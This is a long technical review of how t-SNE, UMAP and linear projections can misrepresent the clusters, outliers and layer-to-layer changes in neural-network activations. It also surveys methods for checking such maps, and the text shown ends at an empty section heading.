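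Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an outlier can be from the other points in a t-SNE map. They divide the width of the gap between the outlier and the remaining points by the largest distance among those remaining points (counting distances below 1 as 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the data, but it can't exceed about 3.27 in a finished map with many points, and it was seldom above 0.2 in their experiments. The proof relies on each image's similarities in the data adding up to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of images. A point very far out in the map would have too little similarity there, and attraction would pull it back in.

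They also mapped 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original 30 dimensions, and most were still separate in a PCA plot. t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records.

The shoe's position among the 7s therefore gives some indication of which digits are nearest to it, but not of whether any digit is close. Checking that requires measuring the distance from the shoe to its nearest digit in the layer itself. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, t-SNE often placed outliers at the edge of a cluster and UMAP tended to put them deeper inside, so a central position in a UMAP plot is no better evidence that an input is familiar.

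### Nearly equidistant images

Li and Mossel extend their result on exactly equidistant points to nearly equidistant ones, such as random points on a sphere with very many dimensions. They prove that if every point has the same fixed bandwidth, the best map places almost all of these points inside a tiny ball.

Published maps don't look like this, and the theorem doesn't imply that they should. If all distances are almost equal, the usual perplexity of 30 forces the bandwidths to be small, which magnifies the minor differences that remain. The theorem also describes the map at the global minimum of the t-SNE objective, while the program may stop at a local minimum. With default settings, Li and Mossel needed 100,000 dimensions before the finished map shrank noticeably.

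A t-SNE map can separate clusters correctly but show little about the structure within them. In one experiment, Li and Mossel took 1,000 random points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. Arora and colleagues' theorem suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps, while Li and Mossel's suggests that the best map squeezes all the points together. t-SNE drew the caps as two separate clusters. But when Li and Mossel coloured the points by another coordinate, the colours were mixed within each cluster, so the positions there revealed almost nothing about which points were close on the sphere.

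Li and Mossel think this result mainly supports the view that both theorems hold at once, with the clusters separated at a very small scale. They also consider that the separation might exist after early exaggeration and disappear later, or that the program might find a local minimum that is more useful than the global optimum. These explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and 20 dimensions are too few to settle what happens in much wider layers.

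In a late layer, the remaining differences between cat images may be spread over many directions, like the differences between points on one cap. A t-SNE plot can then show a real gap between cats and dogs even though its arrangement of the cat images is close to arbitrary.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

A map can also fail to show clusters that exist. Yang and colleagues presented five datasets, including sensor readings from a space shuttle, forest radar data and simulated particle collisions. In each one, near neighbours mostly belonged to the same cluster. The researchers checked this by sorting the table of similarities by cluster and looking for dense blocks along its diagonal. None of the t-SNE maps showed the main clusters. Three looked like a diamond filled with many small groups, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

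Yang and colleagues then tried to repair the maps of the three smallest datasets. They varied the perplexity from 10 to 150, changed how quickly similarity falls with distance in the map, and used two other optimisation algorithms. Most runs with the other algorithms found a lower, and therefore better, value of the t-SNE objective, but the main clusters still didn't appear. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps had worse values of the t-SNE objective than the t-SNE maps did. The missing clusters in these cases were therefore due to the objective, not to a failure to minimise it.

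Haridas and Murray found a smaller conflict of the same kind with their straight line. The run that started from a PCA projection preserved the line better than the run from random positions, but its objective was slightly worse (−5.476 versus −5.482, omitting a constant). A lower objective therefore does not reliably indicate a more faithful map.

None of Yang and colleagues' examples comes from an image classifier, and their datasets have between 58,000 and 11 million points, so it is unclear how often t-SNE misses clusters in a map of 2,000 images. Still, the absence of visible groups in a map of an early layer is only weak evidence that the classes are mixed there.

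### The dispute over whether the maps are useful

Biologists have argued most openly about what t-SNE discards, because they use t-SNE and UMAP to look for cell types in gene activity measurements. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call such maps "counter-productive" even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared.

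Larger distances were preserved no better. Chari and Pachter picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close to each other, and other groups that were all equally far apart. In the two-dimensional map, the two kinds of group were scattered in the same way. They also ranked the cell types by distance from one another, and the rankings in the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. If this carries over to images, a layer's map that places cats next to dogs and far from trucks is only weak evidence about which classes are similar.

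Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances and spreads, the elephant-shaped map scored about as well as, or better than, t-SNE and UMAP.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but argued that the two measures do not capture what the maps are meant to show. When they classified cells by their ten nearest neighbours in the map, accuracy was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot. The cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

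The two groups agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of a cell's nearest neighbours in the original data were still its neighbours in the map. But the new neighbours usually came from the same cell type, which is what matters when asking whether the types mix. Some loss of neighbours is unavoidable with any method. Li and Mossel prove that mapping enough random points from a high-dimensional sphere into a limited area of the plane gives almost every point a close neighbour that was not close before.

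Studies disagree about whether a map loses information about the labels. Chari and Pachter predicted labels from 50 neighbours and were consistently less accurate in two dimensions than in the original data. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and partly different datasets, and were as accurate or more accurate in two dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton's result for MNIST images is consistent with the second finding, as the nearest-neighbour error was slightly lower in the map than in the pixels. So the answer seems to depend on the data and the number of neighbours.

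Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the maps than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration, but Lause and colleagues attribute it to the original distances, which become less informative in high dimensions. Either can be right, depending on what the map is used to judge. In the 512-neuron example, a flat boundary separates the classes with almost no mistakes, yet the silhouette score in the layer is only about 0.05. A map with two distinct groups therefore gives a better idea than the score of how easy the classes are to tell apart. But the same map would hide the large differences between images within each class.

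Even researchers who defend t-SNE don't recommend measuring anything on the map. Kobak and Berens had already warned in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019) that naive uses of t-SNE often misrepresent the large-scale arrangement of the data. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses, such as a possible extra cluster, and then testing them in the original high-dimensional data.

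## How settings and chance create, split or hide clusters

Two t-SNE maps of the same layer can look quite different, because the layout depends on settings the researcher chooses and on the random starting positions of the points. Either can split a class into pieces, merge two classes or widen the gap between them, even though the activation vectors stay the same.

### Perplexity and the number of images

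Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE uses for each image. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) varied perplexity on small artificial datasets whose true structure they knew.

| Data | Maps at different perplexities |
|---|---|
| Two well-separated groups | Two groups from 5 to 50, though with very different shapes |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Striking clumps at 2, an almost even spread at 30 |
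| Three groups of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | Equal gaps at low values, correct relative gaps at 50, one group falsely small at 100 |
| The same with 200 points per group | Wrong gaps at every value they tried |
| A compact group inside a group 50 times as wide | Inner group much too large at 30, outer group drawn as a ring at 50 |

Low perplexity can create false clusters, even in random data. At perplexity 2, each point has only about two effective neighbours, so the points form small clumps with hardly any attraction between them, and repulsion pushes the clumps apart. A low-perplexity map of one class can therefore show many groups even when the layer's activations for that class form none.

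High perplexity can hide small classes. Suppose a map contains ten classes with 20 images each. An image has only 19 possible neighbours in its own class, so at a perplexity of 30, at least 8% of its neighbour probability must go to other classes. At a perplexity of 100, the minimum is 43%. These minimums apply however far apart the classes are in the layer.

The number of images matters because the same perplexity covers a smaller share of a larger class. At a perplexity of 30, fast versions of t-SNE keep each image's 90 nearest neighbours. That is 45% of the other images in a class of 200, but only 1.3% in a class of 7,000. Adding images of the same classes can therefore change the map, as it did for Wattenberg and colleagues' three groups.

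Van der Hoorn and colleagues measure how perplexity affects the links between images before t-SNE lays out the map. For each image, they define precision as the share of its total link weight that goes to images of the same class, and recall as the share of the other images in its class that have a link to it. Raising the perplexity adds links, which tends to lower precision and raise recall. If precision is low, the links already mix the classes, and a different layout won't fix that. If the links match the classes well but the map doesn't, the layout caused the mismatch.

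### Starting positions and the random seed

Most early t-SNE programs started from random positions. A random seed is a number that fixes these starting positions, so reusing the seed reproduces the map, including any features that arose by chance.

Chance affects t-SNE maps much more at some settings than at others. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on points along a trefoil knot, a single closed loop, five times at perplexity 2 and five times at perplexity 50. At perplexity 2, two maps showed a closed loop and three showed it broken in different places. At perplexity 50, all five maps were the same apart from rotations and reflections.

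At the default perplexity, t-SNE can fail to reproduce even a simple circle. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, ran it on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot from a random start but recovered the circle from a PCA start, where each point begins at its position in a scaled-down PCA plot. t-SNE mainly pulls near neighbours together, so if the loop starts out tangled, little in the objective untangles it.

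They also compared the two starts on three biological datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. The correlation between distances in the data and distances in the map was 0.18 to 0.36 with random starts and 0.28 to 0.66 with PCA starts. PCA starts preserve distances better, but a correlation of 0.28 still leaves most of the variation in distances unexplained.

The difference in repeatability was larger. Kobak and Linderman mapped random subsets of the cells and correlated their coordinates with those in the full map. The correlations were 0.06 to 0.33 with random starts and 0.92 to 0.98 with PCA starts. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit because it allowed for reflections but not rotations. A random start can produce the same map turned by 90 degrees, and the correlation would then be close to zero.

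UMAP's large-scale layout also depends on where the points start. Other researchers had reported that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE, but their UMAP program started from an informed layout and their t-SNE programs started from random positions. When Kobak and Linderman started UMAP from random positions too, it did about as badly as t-SNE.

When t-SNE starts from random positions, two parts of a class can end up on opposite sides of another class. Starting from PCA positions makes this less likely if the class stays together in the PCA plot. But if the largest variation in the layer is background brightness, a PCA start may place light and dark pictures of the same class far apart.

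### Stopping too early and pulling too hard

t-SNE also needs enough steps. Wattenberg and colleagues stopped a map of two groups after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and some of the groups looked like lines or single points. They recommend continuing until the map is stable, which took at most 5,000 steps in this example. No fixed number works for every dataset, but oddly pinched shapes are a common sign that the program stopped too early.

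Without early exaggeration, the parts of a cluster are more likely to end up as separate groups. If exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between points, stays on for the whole run, the map looks much like a UMAP map, with denser clusters and more white space. A wide gap between cats and dogs may therefore reflect the strength of attraction set by the researcher or the software's defaults.

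### PCA beforehand and cosine distance

Reducing a layer's activations with PCA before running t-SNE changes the distances from which t-SNE calculates neighbour probabilities, whereas using PCA only to choose the starting positions leaves those probabilities unchanged. Prior reduction can remove noise, but it can also merge two groups within a class if they differ mainly in the discarded directions. Some programs keep the first 50 components by default, so a researcher may apply this step without choosing to.

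The usual distance is Euclidean, but t-SNE can also use cosine distance, which depends only on the directions of two activation vectors:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose three images have activation vectors A = (1, 2), B = (2, 4) and C = (2, 1). The Euclidean distance from A to B is 2.24 and from A to C is 1.41, so C is A's nearest neighbour. With cosine distance, the values are 0 and 0.2, so B is the nearest.

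Cosine distance ignores the length of an activation vector, which in a network's last hidden layer is part of what separates a confident prediction from an uncertain one. Doubling the vector doubles every weighted sum in the output layer. If the biases are zero, the same class still has the highest score, but by a larger margin. The cosine distance between the original and doubled vectors is zero, while the Euclidean distance can be large.

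The openTSNE documentation page *Preserving global structure* compares random and PCA starts, each with two distance measures, on an example dataset. With random starts, points of the same colour appeared on opposite sides of the map for both distances. A PCA start improved this, and combining it with cosine distance looked better still. That judgement was made by eye on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about which distance suits the layers of an image classifier.

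### Moving one point between two groups

Is there a way to tell which parts of a finished map to distrust? Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, looked for one by asking where t-SNE would place a single new image if all the existing points stayed fixed. The new position is the y that minimises

L(y; x) = −2 Σᵢ pᵢ log wᵢ(y) + log Z(y)

where x is the new activation vector, pᵢ its similarity to image i in the layer, and wᵢ(y) its similarity to image i in the map. As before, Z is the sum of w over all ordered pairs of points. Changing x gradually and finding the best y each time shows how t-SNE turns positions in the layer into positions in the map.

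This approach assumes that one extra image hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this on features of CIFAR-10 images and found an overall change of about 4% relative to the size of the map. They started each new run from the previous map, so the check doesn't cover differences between random starts. In an earlier example, a single point made two clusters disappear, which shows that the assumption can fail for unusual images.

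They then took 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. When the point moved from 47% to 48% of the way, its position in the map jumped from one group to the other. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because points with mixed membership end up at the edges of the groups and the groups look too distinct.

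The jump happens because attraction in the map weakens with distance. For a given similarity, the pull at distance d is proportional to d/(1 + d²). Suppose an image is equally similar to cats and dogs, and the two groups are 20 units apart. The pulls cancel at the midpoint. If the point moves 2 units towards the cats, the cats' pull is 8/65, or 0.123, and the dogs' is 12/145, or 0.083, so the point keeps moving towards the cats. In t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, attraction grows with distance, so the point would return to the middle.

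Liu and colleagues prove a general version for two equally large groups that are far apart in the map, centred at θ and −θ. Near the midpoint, the force on a point at y is, up to constant factors,

(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²

where y∥ is the part of y along the line between the groups, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε is the image's slight preference for the group at θ. The y∥ term drives the point away from the midpoint, and the −y⊥ term keeps it near the line. Since θ is large, even a tiny preference can decide which group the image joins.

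Their other fault, the fracture-inducing discontinuity, occurs at low perplexity. The loss L then has many small valleys, and the moving point gets stuck in one after another instead of crossing the map smoothly. When many points get stuck this way, they form small false clusters in arbitrary places. Liu and colleagues also show such fractures in a map of CIFAR-10 features.

### Scores for unreliable points

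Liu and colleagues give each point two scores, neither of which needs class labels. The perturbation score detects jumps between groups. It shifts an image's activation vector by a chosen length λ along each of the first three PCA directions, forwards and backwards, and records the largest movement in the map:

perturbation score of image i = max ‖fᵢ(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

Here e is one of the six directions, yᵢ is the image's current position, and fᵢ gives its new position when the other points stay fixed. A high score means that a moderate change in the activations would move the image far, often into another group.

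The singularity score detects fractures. It is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around a point on the map. If the loss is almost flat in some direction, the score is high and a tiny change in the activations can move the point noticeably. At low perplexity, high scores appear in random places across the map. At higher perplexity, they occur mostly at the edges of clusters.

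Liu and colleagues choose the perplexity beyond which the average of the highest 5% of singularity scores stops falling quickly. For 3,618 mouse brain cells, they chose 95. Three other diagnostic tools gave 10, 145, or either, depending on the rule. Neighbour preservation was nearly the same at 95 and 145 (0.41 and 0.42), so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

The perturbation score is slow to compute. On a laptop, the exact version took 35 seconds per point for a map of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the whole map would take about two days. An approximation that skips unlikely points reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes for the map. Computing the singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

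### A test with texture photographs

Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They combined the 512-dimensional features of 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with those of 1,000 photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. At a perplexity of 100, t-SNE placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. The original features of these misplaced textures resembled those of both CIFAR-10 images and other textures.

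Within these three clusters, the score separated textures from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen texture would score higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is useful for choosing images to inspect, but it would still miss many textures.

Two established methods for finding unfamiliar images did worse, with average AUROCs of 0.698 for kernel PCA and 0.410 for a one-class support vector machine. Liu and colleagues fitted both to the mixed data, including the textures. These methods normally learn from familiar images alone, so the comparison probably understates how well they can work.

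The perturbation score also correlated with the network's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. An image with probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog has an entropy of 0.69, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. The correlations in the three clusters were 0.49, 0.58 and 0.64. These correlations are better evidence than the comparison with the other methods, because the entropy doesn't depend on the map.

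### "Subtypes" and "nothing in between"

A t-SNE map of a late layer can show dog images in two groups even if the layer does not separate two subtypes of dog. Low perplexity can break up a single group, and a random start can leave half the dogs cut off from the rest by another class. If the split disappears at a higher perplexity or with a PCA start, there is little reason to think it reflects two subtypes.

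A split that persists can still be false. Liu and colleagues mapped 1,000 points from a smoothly rolled sheet at a perplexity of 150, and t-SNE tore the sheet in two. The points along the tear had high perturbation scores. Photos of dogs at every angle from side to front might form a similar continuous band in a layer, and a map could cut it in two. The light and dark SVHN digits were a more convincing case of subgroups because the researchers inspected the images and removed the split by changing them.

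The empty space between cats and dogs in a map is also weak evidence that no image lies between them in the layer. t-SNE can place an image that is almost halfway between the two classes at the edge of either group. The network may give that image nearly equal probabilities of being a cat or a dog, even though its point sits in what looks like a clear cluster of cats.

t-SNE doesn't always empty the middle. In Rauber and colleagues' CIFAR-10 map, many of the misclassified images lay in a crowded central region. The proof of the jump concerns one image between two distant groups. A large number of intermediate images can be neighbours of one another, and their mutual attraction may hold them together as a bridge. A visible bridge is therefore better evidence of intermediate images than a gap is of their absence.

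### Colour and choosing among maps

Colouring the points by class shows which classes mix, but it can also suggest clusters that aren't there. If cats fill the left half of an evenly spread cloud and dogs the right half, the colours create a sharp border where the points have no gap. The map would be evidence that near neighbours share a class, but not that the classes form two clusters. Plotting the same map in one colour makes it clear that there is no gap.

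Colour also affects which map people choose. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which people favoured visually striking maps over faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours showed the labels and when people had less time to look.

People often choose plots by eye. *DumbleDR* (2021) studies this practice by asking people to pick "good" and "misleading" scatterplots of image datasets, then uses their choices to identify which measurable properties they respond to. A model built from these choices can predict which plots people will like, but those plots may still misrepresent the data.

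The more maps a researcher tries, the more likely it is that at least one will show a false split. Five perplexities and five seeds give 25 maps. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a striking false split, the chance that at least one did would be 72%. A reader who sees only that map can't tell how many others lacked the split. Selecting the map with the lowest t-SNE objective removes personal preference from the choice, but that map isn't always the most faithful, as the earlier example of the straight line shows.

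### How researchers use the maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that used dimensionality reduction to plot data. It recorded what each paper's researchers read from their plots, and one paper could count in several rows.

| What researchers interpreted | Papers out of 71 |
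|---|---|
| Several clusters compared with each other | 46 |
| Axes, quadrants or other large-scale patterns | 34 |
| The relationship to another variable, often shown by colour | 29 |
| A single cluster | 23 |
| A single point | 9 |
| Several individual points | 8 |
| Outliers | 5 |

Cashman and colleagues say misinterpretation is common. Some researchers interpreted distances between clusters in plots made with methods that don't preserve them, some gave meaning to the axes of t-SNE or UMAP plots, and some ran statistical tests on the reduced data. The counts in the table include all uses, whether or not they were mistaken. PCA was by far the most common method in the sample, and its axes and distances are easier to interpret, so many of the 46 cluster comparisons may have been reasonable.

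Cashman and colleagues found that papers often left out settings such as perplexity. They think most of these papers used the software's defaults, but note that readers can't rule out that a map was chosen from several. They also found that researchers often treated visible separation between known groups as confirmation that the data could distinguish them. To test this, they suggest training a classifier, which can use all the dimensions. A linear probe is such a classifier for a network layer.

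The review excluded computer science, but *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers 136 papers on visual analysis tools. In 44% of them, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of such methods, several of whom regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

They rate t-SNE as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging how well classes are separated, which is what maps of network layers are often used for. The rating for outliers is too generous if outliers include unfamiliar images, since t-SNE placed some of the textures inside clusters of deer and trucks. The rating for class separation combines two questions, how much the classes mix and how far apart they are. t-SNE represents the distances poorly, but it can give useful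 evidence about mixing when the same result appears across reasonable perplexities and starting positions.

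## Comparing layers and checking what a plot suggests

t-SNE computes a separate map for each layer, so changes in position from one map to the next don't necessarily show how the classes move apart as images pass through the network. Each layer has its own number of neurons and its own distances, and each run searches for its own local minimum of the objective. The group of cats can appear in a different part of the next map even if the cats' activation vectors have hardly moved relative to those of other images.

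Rauber, Falcão and Telea demonstrated this on artificial data in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* (2016). They drew 200 points from each of ten Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, then made nine more datasets, each time moving every point 10% of the remaining distance towards the centre of its cloud. By the last dataset, the clouds had shrunk to 39% of their original width, but their centres had not moved. In the t-SNE maps, however, the clusters kept changing places, even after they had become clearly separate.

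The same thing happens with a real network. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, mapped the output of an MNIST classifier after every epoch of training. The network began to stabilise at epoch 30, but the t-SNE and UMAP maps still looked quite different from one epoch to the next until epoch 99.

### Shared seeds and shared starting maps

The simplest remedy is to use the same random seed and the same number of PCA components for every layer, as Hoyt and Owen did for nearly all their maps. This removes one source of variation but doesn't align the maps, because points that start in the same place in two maps can end up in different places. In the experiment with the ten shrinking clouds, every map had the same random starting positions.

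Rotating the finished maps helps only if the layout as a whole has turned or flipped. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the best rotation or reflection Q by minimising

‖XQ − Y‖²

where X and Y are tables of the same images' coordinates in two maps. Suppose cats, dogs, trucks and ships lie at the four corners of a square, in that order. If the next map has turned by 90 degrees, Procrustes analysis can turn it back. If cats and dogs have swapped corners and the other two have stayed put, no rotation or reflection restores the old layout.

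*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) combines both remedies for UMAP. It starts every layer's map from a map of the input images, then shifts, rotates and rescales each result to match the previous layer's map. However, the rescaling also hides any change in the overall size of the map.

Rauber and colleagues tried starting each layer's map from the finished map of the previous layer, but rejected this because the later maps then benefit from all the optimisation that went into the earlier ones. In an extreme example, Rauber, Falcão and Telea took the activations of 2,000 MNIST images in one layer, made 100 identical copies, and mapped the copies in order, each starting from the previous result. The map of the 50th copy looked noticeably different from the first. By then t-SNE had taken 50,000 steps instead of 1,000, and the layout was still changing slowly at 100,000. With real layers,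 a reader could easily mistake such changes for growing class separation.

To avoid this, Rauber and colleagues started every map in the series from the map of the first layer. This biases the later maps towards that layout, so two groups that start far apart may stay apart on the map even if a later layer brings them together.

### Penalties for movement

Dynamic t-SNE, which Rauber, Falcão and Telea proposed, optimises all the maps together and penalises points for moving between them:

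C = Σₜ C[t] + (λ/2n) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖yᵢ[t] − yᵢ[t+1]‖²

C[t] is the ordinary t-SNE objective for map t, yᵢ[t] is the position of image i in that map, and n is the number of images. With λ = 0 the maps are independent. With λ = 0.1, the ten shrinking clusters stayed in about the same places and mainly became more compact in the later maps.

The penalty pulls the maps of earlier layers toward those of later layers, as well as the reverse. If two layouts fit layer 5 about equally well, one with cats and dogs mixed and the other with them apart, the penalty favors the one that looks more like the layer 6 map. Clear separation in a late layer can therefore produce separation in the map of an earlier one, which is a serious problem when the goal is to find the layer at which the classes separate. Rauber, Falcão and Telea recommend comparing the result with λ = 0, which would reveal some of this bias.

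### Joint maps and M-PHATE

Another way to avoid alignment is to put the points from all stages into one map. Rauber and colleagues did this for six stages of training, with 2,000 images at each stage and 12,000 points in total. It worked because they used the same layer every time. Two layers may have different numbers of neurons, in which case the distance between an image's activation vectors in the two layers is undefined. Even if the numbers match, the distance is meaningless, because neuron 5 in one layer has no special connection to neuron 5 in the next.

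M-PHATE gets around this by mapping neurons instead of images. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, by Gigante, Charles and colleagues, describes each neuron by its responses to a fixed set of images, so every description has the same length, whichever layer the neuron is in. The method links neurons that respond similarly in the same epoch, and links each neuron to itself in other epochs. It then plots each neuron at each epoch as a point in two or three dimensions. A network with three layers of 64 neurons, followed for 300 epochs, gives 57,600 points.

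On that network, the M-PHATE map kept only 26% of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours from the same epoch, but ordinary t-SNE kept just 6%. The two methods were about equal for neighbours of the same neuron across epochs, at 95% and 96%. M-PHATE is therefore better at showing which neurons work alike during training. It doesn't show class clouds, because no point represents an image. A version for images could link each image to itself in other layers, but those links would pull its positions together, much as the penalty in dynamic t-SNE does.

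### Arrows between layers

Arrows can show where images move from one layer's map to the next. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, first make aligned maps by minimising

E = λ · E_stress + (1 − λ) · E_alignment

E_stress measures how much distances in the map differ from those in the layer, and E_alignment measures how much the maps differ from each other. The researchers chose this method over t-SNE so that distances between clusters would be meaningful. They then fit a smooth vector field to the movements of 2,000 test images.

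For a perceptron trained on MNIST, the arrows between layers were faint because the digits were already well separated in the first hidden layer. Cantareira and colleagues checked whether the other layers were necessary by training a network with only the first hidden layer. It was 98.49% accurate, compared with 98.41% for the full network. This accuracy comparison is better evidence than the arrows because it doesn't depend on a map.

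On CIFAR-10, the arrows twisted and changed direction instead of pointing outwards. Twisted arrows are hard to interpret because opposite movements cancel. If half the cat images near some point move left and the other half move right by the same amount, the average arrow there has length zero, as if no image had moved.

Alignment can also distort the maps themselves. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that it makes their maps of untrained networks look more like the later, better separated ones. They add that untrained networks separate the digits "even with very small λ values". But in their formula a small λ gives alignment more weight, so as written this doesn't rule out the distortion. The unaligned t-SNE map described earlier is better evidence, because it shows the digits fairly well separated in an untrained perceptron.

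### PCA and one axis per class

Linear projections avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on a random start and can place new images without moving the others. But a plot of two axes can miss separation along others. In Hoyt and Owen's VGG network, airplane images lie at the origin of the first two principal components in layers 30 to 42. Those two components therefore show little about what distinguishes airplanes, but other components may separate them well.

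PCA is particularly weak at a network's output. Suppose a softmax layer classifies ten equally large classes perfectly and with full confidence. The points lie at ten corners and vary equally in nine directions. Any two components show only 2/9, or 22%, of the variation, and the choice of pair is arbitrary. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found that in real softmax layers, too, the first two components are not much better than the third.

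Hoyt and Owen therefore also use the labels to build one axis per class, as a class-specific counterpart to a principal component. An image's score on the axis for class c is

score = u_c · a

where a is its activation vector and u_c holds one weight per neuron. The simplest axis of this general kind points from the mean of all other images to the mean of class c, although Hoyt and Owen model theirs on PCA instead. The scores rank the images of a class from most to least typical. Two such axes, such as one for cars and one for trucks, make a scatterplot whose directions have a meaning.

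In the VGG network, trucks have positive scores on the car axis at layer 30 and negative scores by layer 46. A plausible explanation is that the car direction at layer 30 still reflects features that cars share with trucks, such as wheels, while later layers favour features that distinguish them. The linear probe's accuracy had already levelled off by layer 30, so the change of sign isn't evidence that cars and trucks become separable only after that layer.

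Because class axes are computed using the labels, they can show separation that doesn't exist. Suppose 2,000 points come from one round Gaussian cloud in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and each point gets one of two labels at random. The means of the two groups differ slightly in every direction, and these differences add up to a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations along the line joining the means. In a histogram, this would look like convincing separation, but for new points the gap would be zero on average. Computing the axes from one set of images and plotting a different set avoids this problem.

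### The grand tour

The grand tour is an animation of linear projections. It smoothly rotates the cloud of points in its original space and shows the first two coordinates at each moment, much as a film of a spinning object shows its shape. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger argue that such views have an advantage they call data-visual correspondence, which means that the size of a change in the picture reflects the size of the change in the data.

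Their MNIST network learned to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21. This was hard to see in t-SNE, dynamic t-SNE or UMAP maps, because nearly all the points moved between epochs. In a fixed linear view of the softmax layer, the 1s and then the 7s visibly moved to their own corners.

Linear views also preserve intermediate positions. An image with a probability of 0.5 for sandal and 0.5 for sneaker lies halfway between the corners for those classes. On Fashion-MNIST, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of a triangle, so the network usually confused two of these classes at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates that the network confused all three. In the t-SNE plot, the three kinds of shoe appeared as separate clusters.

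To compare layers, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger remove rotations. A fully connected layer multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix A, and singular value decomposition splits this into

xA = xUΣVᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect the points, while Σ stretches them along separate axes. If a layer multiplies both of its two activations by −1, it only rotates the cloud of points by 180 degrees, but a naive animation would move every point through the origin. After alignment, the cloud stays still. With this method, the separation of shoes from other clothes can be traced back from the output to layer 5.

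A tour works less well in a wide layer. In the earlier example with 512 neurons and class means 10 standard deviations apart, a random two-dimensional view preserves on average only 2/512 of the squared distance between the means. In a typical view, the means appear about 0.6 standard deviations apart, so the classes overlap heavily. Users can drag points or axes to look for a better angle, but they may not find one.

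In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) reduce each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP before the tour and align the layers with Procrustes analysis. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, pictures of dogs with people moved towards the other dogs over several layers, while pictures of people holding fish joined the other fish only at the last fully connected layer. But UMAP is not linear, so a gap in such a tour can come from UMAP and needs the same checks as a gap in a flat map.

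### Using one kind of map to check another

A tour can expose false clusters in a nonlinear map. *dtour* (2026) compares a UMAP map of 276,000 mouse brain cells with a tour of the first eight principal components. UMAP split the choroid plexus cells into two distant clusters, although they formed one cohesive cluster throughout the tour. UMAP also showed the blood cells as an isolated cluster, but the tour showed no comparable gap.

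Structure that appears in a UMAP plot but not in the tour can be real, although *dtour* concludes that it must come from UMAP. For example, if one class formed a hollow sphere around another, the near side of the sphere would cover the inner class in every linear view, so no view would show the gap between them. The nearest neighbours in the original space would reveal the gap.

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws these neighbours as lines on the map. The paper applies it to BERT, a language model, where each point stands for one occurrence of a word. For the word "strike", PCA placed many nearest neighbours in different clusters, while a version of UMAP that aligns successive layers drew three clusters that mostly matched the original space. For "post", the same method drew clusters that didn't match the neighbours in the original space.

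Quality scores can also mislead. For the word "cell", part of the UMAP map scored low on one measure of reliability. A linguist using the tool found that the map had in fact separated three meanings, and that the score was low because a clustering algorithm had merged them. These examples concern words, but the same check takes only a few lines of code for images. Links to neighbours in other clusters are a good reason to doubt a gap, whichever method produced the map.

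### Five common claims

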